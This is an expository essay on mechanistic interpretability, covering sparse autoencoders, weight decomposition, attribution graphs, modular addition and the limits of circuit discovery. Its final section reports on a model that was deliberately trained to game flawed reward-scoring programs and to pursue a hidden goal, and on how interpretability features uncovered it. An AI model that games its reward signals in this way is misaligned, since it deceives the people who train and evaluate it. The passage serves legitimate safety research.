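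The loss can also favour mixed neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The model receives four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens for the other texts, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens. This gives a lower loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training would favour the mixed neuron.

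The same thing happened in real training. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions without knowing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions from the first network's activations. Bricken and colleagues trained one on 8 billion sets of activations from the small language model whose 512 neurons had rated poorly.

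The autoencoder first turns the 512 activations, x, into 4,096 numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

Here Wₑ is a matrix of weights, and b and c are lists of biases. Most of the 4,096 numbers should be zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the directions dᵢ of the entries that are not zero:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce

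‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could achieve a perfect reconstruction by using 512 entries to copy the 512 neurons one by one, and those entries would be no easier to understand than the neurons.

The penalty also makes every reading slightly too low. If a single feature has a true strength of 1, the autoencoder chooses the reading f that minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) penalise the number of active features instead of their strength. They trained autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the largest dictionaries have about a million entries.

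### What it found

One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but it accounts for 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. In the feature's direction, 27 neurons have weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest by that measure are negative. The neuron most similar to the feature in behavior responds to a mixture of languages other than English, so someone examining neurons one at a time would not have found the feature.

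The median feature scored 12 out of 14 on the scale where the median neuron had scored 0. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model from different random weights and found an Arabic feature in it whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first model's Arabic feature. When they forced features to high values, the model wrote text that fitted the features' descriptions. This is important evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on activations, with no information about how the model used them.

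### What it leaves out

To measure how much the dictionary misses, researchers replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's output and ran the rest of the model. With 4,096 features, the loss rose 21 percent as much as it did when all 512 neurons were set to zero. With 131,072 features, 32 times as many, the figure fell to 5.5 percent.

Switching off a whole layer does a lot of damage, so even a small share of that damage can be a large loss. A stricter measure is the point in its training at which the model predicted equally badly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used a dictionary of 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. Without the activity the dictionary missed, the model performed only as well as it had after 10 percent of its training.

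### Features that depend on the dictionary

Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 entries, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. Another dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The researchers suspect that a small dictionary summarises a large one. If so, it is harmless for a feature to split into several in a larger dictionary, and no one needs to know the "right" number of features.

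But the loss function can also create entries that the network doesn't use. When the first two features in the 120-degree example are both present, the point is at (0.5, 0.87), exactly 1 from the centre. Describing it as the two features at full strength gives a penalty of 2λ. A new entry pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would reduce that to λ. If the two features often occur together, the autoencoder will lower its total penalty by adding an entry for the combination, even though the network built it from two parts.

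Different dictionaries can also fit the same activations equally well. The direction (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), and also 0.71 times the sum of (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses pairs like these to prove that, when activations vary along a single line, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly. The proof applies to autoencoders that limit only how many entries may be active. A penalty on the total strength of active entries would favour the single direction (1, 0), because its penalty is λ, compared with 2λ for the first pair. For real dictionaries, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders can work equally well without reproducing the same features.

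Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders can find known features. They made artificial activations by adding up random directions, each representing a feature, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of entries active, found 43 percent.

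This was a hard test because, by the earlier formula, 20 features in 100 dimensions interfere by about 0.45, compared with 0.26 for 160 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, one of the real models in the same study. Still, the result shows that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary is correct.

### Plausible features from random networks

An autoencoder can find readable features even in a network that has learned nothing, which weakens them as evidence. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers tested whether the description could be used to identify the tokens that activated it. In the largest model,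 the scores for trained and random weights overlapped.

A network with random weights still turns the same token into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature for the word "file". When the researchers removed this regularity by replacing each token with fresh noise, the scores fell to about the level of guessing. Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

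So a high average score doesn't show that the features came from training. Bricken's team had tried a similar control on their small model and got single-word features and others they couldn't interpret. Their tests of how a feature affects the output are more informative than a description of when it is active, because a random network doesn't use its features to predict anything.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model and made the autoencoder partly random instead:

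| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readable descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the several "partly random" methods is less random than it sounds, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine with a random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Such a direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, which is far more than chance would give in thousands of dimensions. The results therefore show that directions can be well off target and lose hardly any points on the usual tests, not that random directions are as good as learned ones.

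Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but hopes others will find the new dictionaries useful.

### Curved representations

Some quantities don't fit a list of separate directions. An angle is an example, because 359 degrees is next to 0. A network could store an angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, which takes only two dimensions. The days of the week would also fit on a circle, and "three days later" would be three sevenths of a full turn. Some language models seem to store the days this way.

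An autoencoder has to approximate the circle with straight directions. If only one dictionary entry can be active at a time, eight evenly spaced entries miss up to 15 percent of the squared length of a point. With 16 entries the maximum falls to 4 percent, and with 32 it falls to 1 percent. A larger dictionary always reduces this error, so the features keep splitting and there is no right number of them. A person could read all 32 descriptions, each for a slightly different angle, and not notice that they describe a single quantity.

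This may be why some features split. Bricken and colleagues suggest that their many features for a particular word in a particular context may belong to a two-dimensional family, with the word as one coordinate and the context as the other. If so, the network has a shorter description than the dictionary, but an autoencoder won't produce it. Researchers would have to look for the shape the features form as well as the features themselves.

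### Splitting the weights

Activations are the results of a computation, and the weights do the work. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose core team works at Goodfire, therefore break up the weights directly. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts and a small remainder Δ:

W = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ

Each part is rank-one, like the small updates that made models misaligned. It measures how far the incoming activations point along a direction v, then adds a direction u, scaled by that amount, to the output.

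Many sets of parts add up to the same matrix, so the method looks for a set in which each token needs only a few. A second network predicts which parts the model needs for each token. The training procedure then switches off the others, fully or partly, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. It tries switching them off in random combinations and also searches for the combinations that change the predictions most.

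Testing combinations matters because parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as needed. Testing combinations also discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, because a hundred copies switched on together would give far too large an output.

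The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method had room for 38,912 parts but used about 10,000, and an average token needed 205 of them. Many had clear roles. In the attention step, for example, one part responds to the word "it" and another to "and", "or" and "but". When the researchers varied the limit from half to four times its original size, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), while the dictionaries they used for comparison kept growing.

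| What stays switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed parts, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed parts | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8 to 12% |

The last row applies to a person who wants to read only 205 parts per token. Its figure is close to the 10 percent for GPT-4 but covers nearly all the weight matrices instead of one layer. However, the model is tiny compared with GPT-4, and nobody knows whether the result would hold for a large one.

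The "unneeded" parts can still affect the model's predictions. A 20-step search for the most harmful combination of them changed the predictions moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of difference. After 160 steps, the change was 25. As with images and weights, a targeted change does damage that random ones don't. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete resistance may be an unreasonable requirement, since an intensive search can combine tiny effects that never matter in practice.

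Researchers have begun to try related methods on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each part of the weights to the activation features it uses or produces, which narrows down the many ways to split a matrix. They demonstrate this on Qwen3-8B, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

A description of a weight should let someone predict what changing the weight will do, and Bushnaq and colleagues tested this once. They picked a part active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced its u with the direction for the letter "o". As intended, the model became much more likely to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples got the same result with fewer side effects than the edit. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects in nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers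 chose emoticons because the model had a few parts that dealt with almost nothing else, so most other behaviours would probably be harder to edit.

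## From readable parts to an account of the whole computation

A person could know what every part of a network responds to without knowing how the parts produce an answer, as with the two hidden neurons of the nine-parameter network. A large language model has too many connections for a person to read, so researchers try to find the few that matter for a particular answer.

### Tracing one answer

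In March 2025, Anthropic introduced the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model takes between a prompt and the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It may have first identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it may have learned a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

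To find out, the researchers first needed a more readable substitute for the model's neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes this substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the layer's activations. Each of its features can also contribute to the output of every later layer. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token.

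The researchers then ran the prompt and, wherever the substitute's predictions differed from the real model's, added the difference back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copied the attention pattern, which sets how much each token draws on each earlier one, from the real model. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as Haiku on this prompt.

With attention fixed, the total input to a feature t is a simple sum over the earlier nodes s:

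hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the earlier node and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 1.5. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows with little influence on the answer. The researchers read what is left, label the features, and group similar ones by hand.

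In the finished graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and these two groups together activate "say Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model apparently uses both the two-step route and the direct one.

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a prompt that mentions Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This last test is the most convincing, because a shortcut from Dallas to Austin could not have produced the capital of California.

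Other groups have since built their own versions. Anthropic released tools for open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and according to the interpretability website Neuronpedia, several teams have reproduced many of the original findings. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a version of Gemma 3 that processes images as well as text, but human experts still have to work out the final circuit from the graph.

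### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model was doing.

The error nodes are one reason. In the smaller, 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used for most of their measurements, the best transcoder without corrections chose the same next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the next token was too obvious. Errors also tend to be worst on unusual inputs. When someone asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

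Pruning loses more. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the input to the important nodes came from features still in the graph:

| Nodes kept | Share of important inputs accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

A person can read 27 labels in a few minutes, but at that size over two fifths of the inputs are missing.

Fixing the attention pattern also means that the graph can't explain why the model attended where it did. For example, Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945. The graph shows that the model said "B" because it attended to the "B" in the question. It doesn't show why the model attended to that option and not to 1776 or 1865, which is the main thing to explain.

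Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap four months later. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which each decide separately what to attend to. A head scores an earlier token by combining the current token's values, q, with the earlier token's values, k, through a matrix of weights W. If q and k are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

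qᵀWk = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢᵀWkⱼ

In the war question, certain heads score a token highly when "correct answer" features are active on it, and even more highly when a multiple-choice answer should follow the current token. The researchers confirmed this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C.

With a hundred active features on each side, there are 10,000 feature pairs per head for every pair of tokens. The method also explains each score separately, but the attention a token receives depends on the other tokens' scores too, so a full explanation of why a head attended to one token would have to cover the tokens that received little attention. As recently as February 2026, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.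 They propose splitting the space in which q and k interact into a few readable components.

The substitute might also get the right result by a different method from the original network's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a network built by hand, so its workings are known. The network takes four inputs and computes "(a exclusive-or b) and (c exclusive-or d)". Its first layer works out the two "exclusive-or" results and its second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network matched all its outputs but used no second-layer features. It had learned a table that goes directly from the inputs to the final answer. Training encourages this because it penalises the number and strength of active features, and letting an already active feature contribute to later layers adds little to the penalty.

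The same fault could make a real two-step chain in a language model look like a shortcut. Tests on the original model, such as swapping Texas for California, protect well against this, but they are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and picked the layers where the change had the most effect. In a broader test, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between how strongly the graphs connected two features and how much switching off the first changed the second. Their predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later and much worse many layers later.

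Each graph also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active in all of them. An account of how the model produces "during" would have to combine many graphs, and nobody has a reliable way to do that yet.

### Two ways to add

Arithmetic is an easier test because researchers can check every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku answers "36+59=". One set of features estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another set computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two results together give 95.

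Some of the features in between act as a lookup table, for instance by responding when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers can explain why the model needs them. Suppose one feature tried to detect directly that two numbers add up to 5. Its input is p(x) + q(y), where p and q are the contributions of the two numbers. But

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

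If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive. The right side must then be positive too, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, as the nine-parameter network does for "exclusive or".

This account predicts some of what happens when researchers suppress features. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it answered 91. The researchers also admit that they had mislabelled several features before they checked them against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They couldn't check features for refusing a request, for example, in this way.

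In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered a complete procedure from a much smaller network, a one-layer transformer with over 200,000 weights. It had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37.

The network treats each number as an angle on a circle. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and does the same with b. It then combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

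cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. One value of k isn't enough, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five values of k, so a wrong answer that scores high for one value usually scores low for another. Removing these five frequencies ruined the network's accuracy, but removing the others did not.

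This procedure is hard to guess from the task but short enough to teach. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes later research in which some networks learned this "Clock" algorithm, while others learned a less intuitive one called "Pizza" or something more complicated. An explanation of one network that adds perfectly may therefore not apply to another, so each has to be examined separately.

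### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of a network ought to help predict how well it performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use explanations this way in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a list. With four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists, and running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works.

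A proof can be shorter if it uses the network's mechanism. If the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies what it attends to, the proof can check these two steps separately, which takes far fewer calculations. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. When that understanding was more accurate, the proofs could guarantee a higher accuracy for the network.

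But short proofs often guaranteed much less than the networks achieved, because the networks deviated from the mechanism in small ways that seemed to have no pattern. In practice such errors mostly cancel, as rounding errors do. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up in the same direction.

### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, asks for an accurate estimate instead of a guarantee. In January 2026, it published a collection of tiny networks, along with an account of its attempts to explain three of them. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The three networks had to say which number in a list is the second largest:

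| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

ARC's test is whether someone can calculate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by running it on random examples. This calculation works very well for the smallest network, whose output consists of six straight pieces. In four of them, the signs and sizes of the slopes guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the slopes for the two inputs are equal to within about one part in 2,048. ARC used these facts to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which matched the measured rate. Estimating that rate by running the network would have taken tens of thousands of random examples.

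Checking every piece doesn't work for longer lists, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The pieces would then outnumber the weights they were meant to explain.

For the network with 432 parameters, ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs instead. The network reads one number at a time and has 16 hidden neurons. One of them (call it m) holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Another (r) holds the amount by which the latest number beat that record. When a new number x arrives, they change like this:

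m → ReLU(m + r)

r → ReLU(x − m − r)

If the list starts 3, 5, 4, then after the second number m is 3 and r is 2. After the third, m is 5 and r is 0, because 4 is not greater than 5. Three more neurons each hold the gap between a similar maximum and the latest number, and in two of them the maximum leaves out one of the earlier numbers. ARC used this idea to design a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate, but it needs 22 hidden neurons and differs from the trained network. Most of the remaining 11 neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well.

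Size isn't what makes this 432-parameter network hard to explain, since researchers found the algorithm of a modular addition network with around 500 times as many weights. The comparison is a little unfair because ARC's standard is stricter, but the addition network also has a regular structure that a mathematician would recognise. The 432-parameter network seems to have some regular structure mixed with much that is irregular.

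ARC has made more progress on wide networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a program that estimates such a network's average loss by tracking how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs. This takes less arithmetic than running the network on examples. Random networks have no learned procedure to discover, so the result doesn't show that the method will work on trained ones. ARC conjectures that an estimate based on the weights can always do at least as well as any other method, as long as it can also use information about how training produced those weights.

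### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

An attempt to explain a network may fail more because of the method than because of the network. Jonas and Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying the usual methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It has about 3,500 transistors and was used in early Apple and Atari machines. They simulated the chip running three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

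In one experiment, researchers disabled each transistor in a chip in turn and checked whether each video game would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter for that game, but a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that it had "Donkey Kong transistors". Other methods also found real patterns in the data, but none revealed how the chip processes information in stages.

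Interpretability researchers also use ablation, and they could make the same mistake. The experiment is a good reason to check a proposed role on new tasks, as with the neuron that seemed to mean "both inputs are on" until someone tried the inputs (2, 0). It is weaker evidence that networks can't be understood, because the chip has a short, accurate explanation that these methods missed.

### More than one explanation fits

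An explanation that passes its tests may not be the only one that would. On inputs of 0 and 1, a person could describe the nine-parameter network as counting the inputs that are on and subtracting two if both are, or as checking that at least one input is on but not both. The two descriptions give the same answers for all four possible inputs. In this case, an experiment can tell them apart. With both inputs on, someone can lower the first hidden neuron's value from 2 to 1. Under the "at least one" description, this shouldn't matter because the neuron is still on, but the output changes from 0 to −1, as the counting description predicts.

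Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ambiguities in networks small enough for a computer to check the possible explanations one by one. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that each circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm could pass the causal tests that researchers use to choose between them.

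Backup parts are one way this can happen. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to a total when a light is on, and the network answers "on" if the total is above 0.5. Each neuron alone is a complete circuit for the task, and switching off either one doesn't change the answer. Kamath and colleagues suspect something similar in Haiku. To stop it from repeating a name from earlier in the text, they had to interfere with 3 to 10 percent of its attention heads, apparently because later heads took over when earlier ones stopped. When they prevented the other heads from reacting, they needed to interfere with fewer than half as many.

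Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to fix a known fault. It seems less so for someone who wants to predict what the network will do on untested inputs, because explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree there.

### Searching for circuits can be intractable

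There are 65,536 ways to choose which of 16 neurons belong to a circuit. Each additional neuron doubles that number, so nobody can try them all in a large network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied whether a cleverer search could avoid this for many versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a behaviour. For many of these versions, they proved that no method can be fast on every network unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Several stay hard even if an approximate answer is good enough.

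Some less ambitious searches are fast. Suppose a researcher switches off neurons one at a time, in any order, until the network's answer changes, then switches the last one back on. The neurons still on form a circuit that reproduces the answer, and at least one of them is indispensable. With n neurons, this takes at most n runs. The circuit may not be the smallest, because it may contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

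As with proofs about inputs, these results concern the worst case. A trained network may be much easier to explain than the worst network of its size, for instance because only a few parts matter for each answer or because a group of neurons is almost separate from the rest, like the five that ARC found. Attribution graphs take advantage of this by keeping the strongest connections, though the result isn't guaranteed to be the smallest possible explanation. A fast method could still usually work on the networks people train, even though the theorems rule out one that always works.

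### Explanations that AI writes

If people are too slow to search a network, AI systems can do some of the work, as agents did when they described neurons for Goodfire. This raises the question of who has to understand the result. Ameisen and colleagues say that features must make sense to people, but that in future it may be enough for features to make sense to AI. ARC is looking for algorithms that calculate useful facts from the weights, and says "interpretability" is perhaps not the best description of its approach.

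An AI agent can hold more in memory than a person, so it may find an accurate explanation that is too long for anyone to read. If this were the only explanation, the agent would understand the network better but people would not. People could still come to trust the explanation by testing the agent's predictions, much as they can trust a proof that a computer has checked.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn what a network has learned. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters new ideas from AlphaZero, a program trained by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished the moves it selected from the alternatives. They kept only the directions that a second network could learn from examples and that seemed new compared with human games. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles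 based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new puzzles than on the first set.

Only four players took part, and practice with unusual puzzles may explain part of their improvement. They learned to use the concepts without learning how the network computes them. Still, they learned concepts from the network's hidden layers that no person had designed, and they did so from examples, without a description in words. But they were some of the best players in the world, and the game has fixed rules and clear results.

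Mario Krenn, a physicist whose programs design new experiments, worries about AI producing solutions that work but that physicists can't follow. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On Scientific Understanding with Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an oracle whose predictions are always right. It would be extremely useful, but they think it would not satisfy scientists, who would also want to know how it reached its predictions. Their test of understanding, borrowed from the philosophy of science, is whether a person can recognise a theory's typical consequences without doing the exact calculation. A person can pass this test by knowing that the output of the nine-parameter network rises and then falls, but not by only having an agent's correct predictions.

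Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*. They argue that circuits and graphs are simplified substitutes for a model, and that people can mistake the concepts they used to simplify it for the model's own. They would rather judge an explanation by what people can do with it. In their example, a clinic refers patients with chest pain to a heart specialist if they score at least 2 points. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised blood marker adds 1, and being over 65 adds half a point, while a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace and no blood result yet has 1.5 points, and everyone can see that a raised marker would bring the total to 2.5, enough for a referral. A chatbot can give equally sensible reasons for its advice without committing to what would change that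 advice.

The warning about labels is fair, as the mistakes in the addition study show, but experiments can also support a label. People gave the name "Texas" to a group of features, and replacing those features with the ones called "California" made the model answer "Sacramento".

### How much understanding is enough

Researchers disagree about whether full reverse engineering is a sensible goal. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now prioritizes particular safety problems, an approach he and his colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. On this view, partial understanding is worth having whenever it helps solve them.

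ARC thinks that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. It argues that if researchers still struggle to explain a few hundred parameters, they are unlikely to fully explain a model with billions first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six directions in the field, and warns that as models grow, the gap between what they can do and what people know about how they do it may widen. An earlier review, *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), concluded that most studies deal with fragments of the problem, such as locating a feature or finding one circuit, and that these don't yet explain whole networks.

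One experiment by Lindsey and colleagues illustrates both positions. They examined a model that other researchers had secretly trained to get high scores from the flawed programs that rate chatbots' answers. Those programs supposedly gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself and to recipes that contain chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the programs' known flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of an extra verse from about 48 percent to 12 percent. Lindsey's team did not need to understand the rest of the model to do this, although it helped that they already knew about the hidden goal.

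The same features explained much less of the chocolate recommendation. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model said "Chocolate", and the graph showed that this answer came mostly from ordinary cooking features unrelated to the scoring programs. Suppressing the features for the hidden goal still changed the answer to "vegetables". But someone who relied on those features to detect the goal's effects would have missed the main way training had made the model recommend chocolate.
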